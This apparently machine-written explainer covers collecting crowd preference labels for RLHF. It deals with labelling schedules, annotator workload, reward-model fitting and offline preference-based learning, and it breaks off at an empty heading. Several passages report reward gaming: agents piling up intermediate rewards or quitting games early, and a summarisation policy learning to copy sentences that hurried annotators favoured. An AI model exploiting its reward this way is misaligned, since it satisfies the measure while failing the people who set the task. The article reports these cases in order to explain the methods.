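# Collecting human preference labels from crowds before training: label quality, cost and the burden on annotators

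## What is a preference label, and when can it be collected?

A preference label records which of two behaviours one person judged better. The behaviours may be two short clips of a simulated robot or two replies from a chatbot. Engineers collect thousands of these labels, fit a model to them, and use that model to train a machine towards the behaviour people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which proposed that a machine could learn its goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. ChatGPT made the method famous. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents it as one part of the longer process that turns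 a raw language model into a usable assistant.

The people who supply preference labels are called annotators. Some are researchers or contractors who have been briefed. Many belong to a crowd, a large pool of workers that a platform or vendor recruits. Each worker supplies some of the labels, usually without special training. Annotators can work while the machine is training or finish before training begins. The timing determines which behaviours they see and affects their working day.

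### Why people compare behaviours

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which a machine chooses what to do next. For example, a robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. One complete run is called a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is called a segment.

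A video game's score can serve as a reward, but most useful tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward has to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is far from clear which formula over camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether a table is clean. A designer could reward only the finished job, but an untrained robot finishes so rarely that it learns almost nothing. The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards along the way, but agents can exploit these. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

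People can convey the goal in other ways, but each has a drawback. They can demonstrate the task, though few can demonstrate how a many-jointed machine of non-human shape should walk. They can reward every action by hand, which is impractical for a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They can also rate each behaviour on a scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings early in their work at the AI company OpenAI and found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings. Comparing also takes less skill than demonstrating, because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

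### From a choice to a score

In this method, researchers show an annotator two behaviours and record which one the annotator chooses. They then fit a reward model to the recorded choices and train the policy on the reward model's scores.

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the annotator watched two clips and could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The system recorded a clear preference with all the weight on the preferred clip, split the weight evenly for a tie, and left out pairs that the annotator could not compare. For language models, the record usually contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Some interfaces also let annotators rate how strongly they prefer the chosen response, on a scale of five or eight points, though Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the rating to a plain win or loss before training. Ziegler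 and colleagues showed annotators four responses at once to get more use from the effort of reading a long prompt.

A label is always relative. The chosen response may be wrong, and merely less wrong than its rival.

The reward model is a neural network that gives any behaviour a score. To fit it, engineers need a rule that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If behaviours A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

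$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

For a robot clip, the score is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts at each moment, so a single judgement about the whole clip helps train the predictions for every step in it. For a language model, the score is usually one number for the whole response. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so 3 against 2 gives the same probability as 103 against 102.

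Fitting then means adjusting the network until its probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if the annotator chooses A, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if the annotator chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all the labels, and less expected choices produce stronger corrections. Here, choosing A widens the gap between the two scores with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, while choosing B narrows it with a gradient of magnitude 0.73.

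Suppose a hundred people judge this pair and 73 choose A. The 73 small pushes that widen the gap and the 27 large ones that narrow it cancel, so the gap stays at 1. The formula therefore treats a split vote as measuring how much better A is. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from this that annotators who sometimes err can reveal more than infallible ones. An infallible annotator shows only which of two behaviours is better, while the error rate of fallible annotators also shows by how much, provided that errors become rarer as the difference grows.

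That proviso doesn't always hold, since people also make mistakes on obvious pairs. Under the plain formula, one mistake on a pair 10 points apart produces a loss of about 10 and shifts the scores a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and the loss from any one answer at about 3. The standard formula also gives each behaviour one score, whoever is judging, so with a crowd it can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with different tastes.

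Once the reward model fits the labels, it can score the policy's behaviour in place of the annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise that score, over millions of scored examples if necessary, without further human labels. This makes the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. When the policy is a language model, engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues give as one reason that the reward model is valid only within a certain range. It was trained on the kind of text that annotators judged, and the policy can begin to produce different text during training.

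### Three schedules

Annotators can supply their labels on three schedules, which differ in whose behaviour they judge and in who has to wait for whom.

| Schedule | Behaviour that annotators judge | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Online | The current policy's, throughout training | Training stops if labels run short; annotators stay available until it ends |
| Batched | That of the policy from the latest round | Training waits while annotators label; annotators have no new pairs while it retrains |
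| In advance | Behaviour that exists before training starts | Training waits once, for the full set; annotators then leave |

Annotators can label online without having to answer on demand. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another to finish. The policy was training, people were comparing clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was being fitted to their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this asynchrony essential to practical RLHF, because the agent need not stop for each answer and the person need not be present all the time.

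Ziegler and colleagues published their rule for keeping labeling in step with training. Before training began, they set how many labels they needed at each point in a run of two million practice episodes. Demand was heaviest at the start, and three quarters of the labels collected after the initial batch had to be in by the halfway point. If the annotators fell behind this schedule, training paused. To keep the annotators from running out of work, the system sent out new requests early enough that at least 1,000 were always waiting for an answer. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during the run. The same rule describes collection in advance if the initial batch contains every label the project will use.

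Batched collection lies between the two. Annotators label a set of pairs, engineers refit the reward model and retrain the policy, and the new policy generates the next set of pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared all three schedules at Google DeepMind. Its online method updated both models after every 64 choices, while its batched method updated them after every 25,600, each time retraining both from their starting points on all the labels gathered so far. Shorter rounds bring the labels closer to the current policy but require more computing. In this experiment, though, the labels came immediately from a larger AI model trained to imitate human choices. A real crowd would have to return 64 answers before each online update, so the slowest annotators would set the pace.

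If preference labels are collected before training, annotators don't have to be available during it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) presents RLHF as an inherently online problem that practitioners turn into an offline one because keeping people in the loop costs too much. They generate responses, pay people for their preferences among them, and store the result as a dataset.

The behaviour in such a dataset can come from almost any source, including the model about to be trained, an older version of it, an unrelated model, or even a robot moving at random. Practitioners often call preference data "on-policy" if it comes from the model in training, but Lambert points out that they use the term more loosely than reinforcement learning theorists do. Theorists require data from the latest version of the policy, while practitioners accept data from the current family of models,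 so a team may call its labels on-policy even if it finished collecting them before training began.

### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" is even more confusing, because it can describe either the labels or the training of the policy. Labels are offline if annotators give all of them before training starts, and policy training is offline if the policy learns only from recorded behaviour. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for the labels. In its terms, offline RLHF has only a preference dataset collected earlier, while online RLHF can collect more preferences during training. A roboticist will take "offline reinforcement learning" to refer to the policy. Labels and policy training can each be offline or online, in any combination.

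In the baseline that Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF, labels are collected offline but the policy is trained online. People label only responses from the initial model, and the reward model is final before the policy starts to change. At every training step, the policy then writes new responses, which the reward model scores and no person sees. This arrangement is natural for a language model because generating a new response takes only computing time.

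Running a physical robot can break something, so *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) proposes a method that uses recorded movements and needs no new trials. The method shows a person pairs of recorded segments, fits a reward model to their answers, and trains the policy on the same recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze, and the person preferred counter-clockwise circuits. No recording contained a full circuit, but the policy learned to complete one by joining pieces of different journeys.

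Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a fully offline method for language models that trains the policy directly on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A team can also repeat DPO in rounds and have annotators label the newest policy's responses between rounds. The labels then arrive in batches, but training within each round is still offline.

Recordings can be fixed before labelling starts while the questions about them are still being chosen, as in the work of Shin and colleagues. After each answer, their method searched the stored recordings for the pair whose comparison would be most informative for the reward model, and asked about that pair next. This active selection needs a person available to answer, even though the robot's behaviour has already been recorded. A crowd can answer on its own schedule only if the questions are fixed as well as the behaviour.

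"Decoupled" also needs care because its meaning varies. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to any system in which reward learning runs as a separate process, even if labels arrive throughout training. Elsewhere, and below, decoupled collection means that all labels are collected before training begins.

### What labelling demands of annotators

Annotator burden has four parts: the number of labels, the time each one takes, the difficulty of the judgement, and the time annotators spend waiting or on call. A change that reduces one can increase another.

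Papers report the number of labels most readily, but it isn't very informative without the time per label. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair because each clip lasted only a second or two. Showing them whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had done, would have taken about ten times as long per comparison. The number of labels can also exceed the number of pairs. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different annotators to measure how often they agreed, so they collected 120 answers for every 100 questions.

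The difficulty of labelling depends heavily on which pairs annotators see. One common form of active selection picks the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these pairs have nearly equal scores, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that they are also the hardest for a person to judge. A project can therefore halve the number of labels it collects but leave annotators with only the hardest pairs. Other selection rules favour questions that people can answer with confidence. Pairs from early in training can be hard for a different reason, since an annotator may have to choose between a very bad attempt and an irrelevant one.

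The number of labels collected doesn't show how long annotators spent waiting. If an annotator has to wait while an algorithm searches for the most informative question, it may be better to ask a decent question immediately than an excellent one a minute later. When labels are collected online, during training, annotators may also have to stay available until training ends, even when they have nothing to label.

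Dividing the work among a crowd also reduces the burden on each annotator, but it does not reduce the total and may increase it. Suppose a project needs 10,000 comparisons at 4 seconds each, or about 11 hours of work. One annotator would face more than a full working day of almost identical decisions, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that fatigue can make answers less reliable. In a crowd of 200, each person would make 50 comparisons in under three and a half minutes. But if each person also needed five minutes to read the instructions, the crowd would spend nearly 17 hours reading, which is more time than the comparisons take.

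## What does labelling during training demand of people?

The contractors who labelled for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 booked their shifts in a spreadsheet. At about the scheduled time, a contractor opened a web page and saw two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari video game, each one to two seconds long. The contractor pressed the left or right arrow key to pick the better clip, the up arrow to record a tie, or the down arrow for "can't tell". The labelling continued for several hundred to several thousand pairs, depending on the task. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the reward model kept adjusting to the contractors' answers.

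The contractors needed little preparation. They read a short description of the task and a rule for comparing clips. For the simulated robot Hopper, for example, the better clip was the one where the robot's centre moved to the right, and height broke ties. Contractors on the Atari tasks first played the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length to save the contractors' time. People needed a moment to understand any scene, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved almost no time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held.

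### Five hours of answers, spread over a day

At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds a pair, the 700 labels for each robotics task would take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 used for the Atari games would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues put the human time at 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their upper figure holds only if the Atari contractors averaged about 3.3 seconds a pair, near the fast end of the range. In their introduction, they give the lower bound as fifteen minutes, which is enough for only 300 labels at 3 seconds a pair.

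They calculated these totals from the answering time, so the totals exclude the instructions, the five minutes of play and any time contractors spent waiting.

Contractors probably had to wait a good deal, because an Atari run took about a day and the need for labels was uneven. They first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. The planned labelling rate then fell during training, to half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed some later labels to keep it up to date as the agent reached new situations.

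If the agent trained at a steady speed and covered its 50 million steps in 24 hours, the schedule would require a new answer about every 4 seconds at the start and about every 45 seconds at the end. One contractor working without a break could just about keep up at the start, but would be idle for roughly nine tenths of the time by the end. Short shifts spare any one person that wait, but someone still has to be available throughout the run. The server also occasionally ran out of clips. When this happened, contractors were instructed to wait a minute, refresh the page, and message a researcher if nothing came after a couple of minutes.

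Contractors could follow the planned labelling schedule only approximately. On the Hopper task, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the robot's progress became irregular. Christiano and colleagues ran each robotics task only once with human labels, so they could not average out the irregularity.

An uneven pace of labelling may have done more damage on Atari, where human labels often did no better than simulated, error-free labels with 40% fewer answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling in bursts may have concentrated the answers on a narrow range of game situations. They also mention mistakes and disagreements between contractors who shared a run, and they did not separate these causes. If they are right about the bursts, when a contractor works can affect what the reward model learns, even if every answer is correct.

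Labels also went out of date. For the Atari games, the reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that newer ones would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer used, although contractors had spent two hours or more providing them.

A follow-up the next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), used even more labels: up to 6,800 per run, 500 of them at the outset and 6,300 during training. At 3 to 5 seconds each, that is between 5.7 and 9.4 hours of labelling. Ibarz and colleagues considered comparisons an inefficient way to learn from people, since an annotator supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Training the agent on expert demonstrations first typically halved the human time needed to reach a given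 level of play. But simulated annotators answered in most runs, so this saving is mainly a reduction in the number of labels. Someone also has to make the demonstrations, and Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating a task burdens people more than judging it.

### Making the machine wait

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended online labelling to language models, using freelance annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI. Their software delayed the policy's training whenever labels were late, so training did not depend on annotators keeping to a schedule.

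The rule sets a minimum number of labels, $l(n)$, that must have arrived before practice episode $n$ begins. In each episode the policy writes one response and receives a score from the reward model. If $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training and $N$ is the final total, then for a run of 2 million episodes

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

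The largest runs, which taught a model to summarise text, used 60,000 labels. If annotators had supplied 10,000 of those in advance, the requirement would have grown like this:

| Training completed | Labels required so far | New labels per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 25% | 31,875 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 25 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 0 |

The software used the same formula to maintain the reserve of 1,000 unanswered questions. Whenever it had sent out fewer than $l(n) + 1{,}000$ requests in total, it sent another batch, with responses from the current policy. Slow labelling at Scale therefore wasted computer time but did not leave people idle. The reserve introduced some delay, so the policy could change while its earlier responses waited in the queue.

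Ziegler and colleagues refit the reward model 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels collected, so about three quarters of the refits fell in the first half of the run. Each time, they started from the original language model and trained for one pass over all the labels collected so far.

### Three complaints about online collection

Although this procedure worked, Ziegler and colleagues planned to replace it with collection in batches for three reasons. The first was the software, which had to gather labels, fit the reward model and train the policy all at once. It took longer to develop than three separate programs would have, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. Debugging was also difficult because they couldn't easily change one component at a time. They often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then go back online until the next one appeared.

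Their remaining complaint was that quality control came too late. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these test questions with real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on the test questions. With online collection, some of a poor worker's answers could be used to train the reward model before Scale identified the worker. The team often noticed a drop in quality only after training had finished, sometimes well after.

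The test questions also became less useful during a run. Scale had built them from the initial model's responses, so at first freelancers couldn't distinguish them from real questions. As the policy's style changed, the two kinds of question began to look different. The numerical ratings that Ziegler and colleagues tried early on had a related problem, because they drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the current policy's responses.

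Ziegler and colleagues found that annotators preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and they suspect that some annotators checked for copying because it let them work quickly. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The team had not intended this, and they say they missed it partly because quality control is difficult when labels are collected during training. They still needed labels collected this way to get their best summaries.

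Most of the extra work described in these complaints fell on engineers and Scale's staff, but annotators did some of it too. The published label totals leave out their answers to screening questions, along with the discarded answers of workers who performed poorly. Ziegler and colleagues say that for a short run this uncounted work can easily exceed the labelling itself. The researchers also required fast turnaround even when they collected labels in advance, because they had expected online collection to be crucial. Their experiments therefore don't show how much better the labels would have been if annotators had had more time.

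People who label during training can also notice when it goes wrong. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving every annotator a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull. That would add a duty to the annotator's job, and it would help only if someone was labelling at the time.

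### Watching an agent learn

Christiano and colleagues timed the answers and Ziegler and colleagues counted the labels, but neither team reported how demanding annotators found the work. Later studies have involved people more continuously. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults to guide agents through a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. Participants watched the agent learn and moved a mouse over a window to show how well it was doing at each moment. They had to keep watching, though they didn't have to choose between clips or press any keys. Each received $20 per session.

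Zhang and colleagues describe live guidance of an agent as "time-consuming and cognitively demanding", so they trained a model to imitate each person's feedback and take over after about ten minutes. This description was their reason for building the system, not a finding of the study. Participants took six cognitive tests beforehand, including tests of reflexes and mental rotation, but these measured their abilities, not the effort of guiding an agent. The sample was large for this field. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier studies of live guidance had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers.

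Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, turned the same 50 people's ratings into comparisons. Each person had given five minutes of feedback on bowling and ten on each of the other games. Ji and Chen compared every pair of ratings within a window of ten consecutive ratings, about 5 seconds of feedback, and recorded a tie when two ratings differed by less than 5% of the full range. Each window gives 45 pairs, so ten minutes of feedback, cut into separate windows, gives 5,400 comparisons. Contractors choosing between clips at the 2017 pace would need 4.5 to 7.5 hours to make that many. The derived pairs carry less information than 5,400 separate judgements because they come from only 1,200 ratings. But they show that the number of labels can be a poor measure of human work when software generates them.

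Ji and Chen kept the windows short because they believe people change their standards as an agent improves. An observer may reward any exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. As evidence, they show that individual participants gave very different ratings to clips that looked alike. But tiredness or wandering attention, which Ji and Chen also name as sources of noise, could produce the same scatter, so the ratings alone can't show whether a viewer became stricter or lost interest.

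### Burden inferred from label counts

Other researchers treat the number of labels as a sign of the burden. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) call ordinary pairwise comparison a massive workload and point out that a simulated robot needs over 700 comparisons to learn to walk forward. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 comparisons take less than an hour. The work may well be tedious, as they argue, but the number of comparisons isn't enough to show that.

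Their alternative lets a person sort clips into groups and judge one group better than another, which yields many preferences at once. In an evaluation with experts, participants recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than by comparing pairs for the same length of time. The work was faster but may not have felt lighter, because users also had to explore a chart of the agent's behaviours and decide which groups to compare.

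*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes reducing the burden on annotators by asking only about the actions on which the system is least certain. The experiments used simulated feedback, so they could show that an agent learned faster from a given number of answers, but not what giving those answers would demand of people.

### Burden measured with questionnaires

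The usual way to measure effort directly is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task they have just finished for such things as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Few robotics researchers use it in this setting. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. It lists five that assessed cognitive load and eight that counted pieces of feedback. The review included only studies that examined effects on the human as well as on the robot, so the proportion measuring load across the field is probably lower. Most of the pilot studies in the review had fewer than 25 participants.

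Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 44 people sorted crates beside a robot in virtual reality and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance from others. For 21 of them, a question appeared after every third crate the robot carried away. The other 23 opened the question whenever they wished. The prompted group gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 in the other group, and the researchers found no credible difference in cognitive load. They conclude that the prompts produced more data without additional effort.

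That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The 95% interval for the difference in load ran from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so there could be a real difference in either direction. The prompted group gave only about four more answers in a session of up to 15 minutes, and participants spent most of that time sorting crates. A contractor in 2017 could give four answers in 20 seconds. The robot also followed a fixed navigation program and learned nothing from the feedback, so participants never had to adjust to a changing agent. The timing did affect the answers. Feedback that people chose to give matched their sense of safety much better than feedback given on request.

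Which pairs people see may matter more for effort. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which robot trajectories to show, participants used three selection methods and completed the NASA-TLX after each. The median workload was 1.83 with *CRED*, against 2.67 and 2.33 with the two alternatives. Individual scores varied widely, with an interquartile range 1 to 1.9 points wide depending on the method, so many people's experiences must have overlapped across methods. The researchers limited the study to three methods to avoid tiring participants. They used the learned rewards on physical robots only afterwards, so the scores measure the effort of answering selected questions, but not of keeping pace with a policy in training.

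In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips from a fixed dataset and reported a mean workload of 2.05 out of 7. This is close to the *CRED* medians. However, these participants rated single clips instead of comparing pairs, and they judged different tasks, so the similarity doesn't show whether labelling during training is harder than labelling in advance.

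## Can an agent learn a task from labels a crowd gave before training?

Stored recordings can teach an agent how a robot moves and what its actions lead to, but the agent needs the preference labels to learn which behaviour people want.

### From recordings to a policy

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-phase procedure that learns a reward from a small labelled set, then uses it to score a much larger unlabelled one. The recordings store the robot's state at each moment, the action it took and the state that followed, but no rewards. Software cuts the recordings into segments a few seconds long and pairs the segments for people to compare. A reward model fitted to their answers then scores every step of every recording, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the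 scored recordings.

Gao and colleagues got much better results on four hopping and walking datasets when they used the labels to score all the recordings than when they trained a policy only to copy the clips people had preferred. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, copying the preferred clips gave scores between 0.4 and 22.2. Fitting a standard reward model to the same labels and scoring every recording with it gave results between 64 and 91.

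In the last step, the algorithm has to improve on the recordings without trying anything new. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which trains the policy to copy recorded actions but gives more weight to the ones that turned out well. The weight on an action is

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, $V$ is the expected total from the state in which the robot took it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours good outcomes. An action that beat expectations by $\beta$ gets a weight of about 2.7, and one that fell short by $\beta$ gets about 0.37. The policy therefore learns the first roughly seven times as strongly as the second.

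Judgements of whole clips can produce misleading scores for single steps, even if every judgement is right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time, against a safe choice that is better on average. The gamble appeared five times in their four labelled pairs and succeeded three times. They fitted the standard reward model 500 times, and it always predicted all four labels correctly. But in almost half of the runs it scored the decision to gamble above the safe choice, because each preference for a clip in which the gamble succeeded also raised the score of the decision to gamble. Their method corrects for this by using the unlabelled recordings to estimate how often each outcome follows a decision.

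### Learning a circuit that no one recorded

Shin, Brown and Dragan introduced a version of this procedure that chooses its questions as it goes in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), and expanded the work in 2023. Their orbit experiment illustrates what labels can add to recordings. A point-like robot learned to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, even though none of the recorded journeys it learned from did so. One of the researchers gave the labels by comparing short snippets of the journeys.

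The robot's state included its velocity as well as its position, so the reward model could learn that moving up the right-hand side was good and moving down it was bad. At each corner, some recorded journeys happened to turn the right way, and the policy learned to copy those, so it completed the circuit and kept going. Later, all six participants in a pilot study successfully taught the robot the same behaviour. Shin and colleagues describe the number of questions as small but don't give a figure for the orbit.

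In a similar task, the robot had to reach a goal while staying out of a forbidden area in the middle of a maze. It learned the longer way round after 25 selected questions. Another experiment used 1,000 recordings, each 200 steps long, of random movements by a cart with a pole attached to train one policy to balance the pole and two others to spin it in opposite directions. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 steps per recording, and for 111 steps under the trained policy. Counter-clockwise spinning rose from 72 steps to 190, and clockwise from 71 to 128. All three policies were trained on the same recordings, so the differences in their behaviour must have come from the preferences.

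### When a constant reward works just as well

On many standard tasks, a policy's good performance isn't reliable evidence that it learned the task from the crowd's labels. Shin and colleagues trained policies on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, with three versions of the reward: the true reward, zero at every step, and the dataset's average reward at every step. The two constant rewards contain no information about which behaviour is better, but on most of the datasets, policies trained with them did about as well as policies trained with the true reward.

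For example, a policy for Hopper, the one-legged robot, that learned from recordings of a half-trained policy scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zero reward. On the matching dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the scores were 4,096, 3,984 and 3,898 respectively, while a random policy scored −286. A reward model fitted to meaningless labels might therefore look successful on such a task.

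Part of this follows from how AWR weights actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero, and every recorded action gets a weight of 1. The policy then copies the recordings, which works well if they show competent behaviour. Other offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because they can't test untried ones. A constant positive reward can even be informative if a recording ends when the robot falls. Longer recordings then have a higher total reward, so the algorithm favours actions that keep the robot upright.

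To find tasks where the reward matters, Shin and colleagues calculated how much performance drops without it:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\max(S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{best}},\ 0)}{S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{true}}$ is the score with the true reward, and $S_{\text{best}}$ and $S_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst scores among the two constant rewards and a random policy. They kept tasks with a drop of about 20% or more, though in 2021 they had set the threshold at 25%. Five of the 17 tasks passed. They then trained on those tasks with preference labels from a script that always marked the segment with the higher true reward as preferred.

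The table puts the results on a scale where the true reward gives 100 and a random policy 0. The last column shows the better of the two constant-reward scores on the same scale.

| Task | Labels | Score with labels | Score with a constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 10 | 93.5 | 13 |
| Medium maze | 15 | 86.4 | −11 |
| Merging traffic on a motorway | Total not given | 89.0 | −73 |
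| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 200 | 113.7 | 80 |
| Kitchen robot, complete demonstrations | Total not given | 105.0 | 75 |

The maze and traffic results are the convincing ones. In both mazes, a handful of labels was enough for the agent to learn most of what it could from the true reward, whereas it learned little or nothing from a constant reward. HalfCheetah barely passed, and its high score means little. Even with the true reward, AWR earned only 11 points from the random recordings, compared with 4,096 from the better ones. All these results are averages over three runs, with labels free of human error.

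Whether a task passes also depends on the algorithm. Shin and colleagues repeated the test with three other algorithms, using a slightly different formula for the drop. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), the kitchen task's drop falls below 20%, but HalfCheetah's "medium-replay" dataset, which contains everything recorded while a policy trained to a medium level, clearly passes. CQL scored 5,603 on that dataset with the true reward and 1,145 with the average one, while AWR had scored 4,138 and 3,935. A list of suitable tasks is therefore only a starting point, and an experiment with human labels should include its own constant-reward comparison.

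### Fifteen labels from six people

The six pilot participants also each labelled 100 randomly chosen pairs from the medium maze, where the reward matters. Shin and colleagues then trained policies on 15 labels at a time, taken either from one participant's labels or from all 600.

With 15 labels drawn at random from one person, the policy scored 119.8 on average, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the better constant reward. Human labels therefore achieved most of the true reward's gain over a constant reward, and none of the six participants' labels failed. With 15 random labels from the combined set, the score was 122.5, a difference small enough to be chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that a larger pool gives the algorithm more informative questions to choose from, but this can't explain the improvement here, because the size of the pool shouldn't matter when labels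 are drawn at random.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn a task from labels people gave before training. However, six participants is a small crowd, and steering a point through a maze is easy to judge.

### A crowd of about a hundred

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tried the procedure on a much larger scale. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics, to label pairs of 2- to 4-second clips for 30 tasks. One task had 4,000 pairs and the others had 2,000 each, for a total of 62,000. Playing every pair once, side by side, would take 60 hours, or 36 minutes per worker if they shared the work equally.

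Besides watching clips, the workers read detailed rules for their task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, the instructions also recommended playing for at least ten minutes. Yuan and colleagues checked the labels against a small set of expert answers and discarded those below an accuracy threshold, so their results come from a crowd with some preparation and filtering.

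The rules also left limited room for personal taste. In the left-turn driving task, a car that finished was better than one that didn't, and a car that stayed on the road without a collision was better than one that left the road or crashed. If neither rule separated the two cars, the faster one was better. Workers could call the pair equal if their average speeds were within 0.2 metres per second. Most of these labels record how well people applied the researchers' definition of good behaviour.

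Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the crowd's labels, on scripted labels based on the hand-designed true reward, and on that reward itself. The table gives their averages for implicit Q-learning (IQL), the most consistent of their three main algorithms, with a simple reward network for the robot tasks.

| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, walking and running (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
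| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 28.6 | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Driving, % successful (3 scenarios) | 70 | 63 | 71 |

The row for the robot hand covers the six datasets in the published list of labelled data. Yuan and colleagues also report results for three "expert" datasets that are not on that list.

On these averages, the crowd's labels were about as useful as error-free ones, but the choice of algorithm and reward network can matter more than who gave the labels. With another algorithm, TD3BC, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 23 points lower on the hopping, walking and running tasks than agents trained on scripted labels. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the simple reward network with a transformer, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 8 points higher than those trained on scripted labels.

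### How much did the crowd's labels teach?

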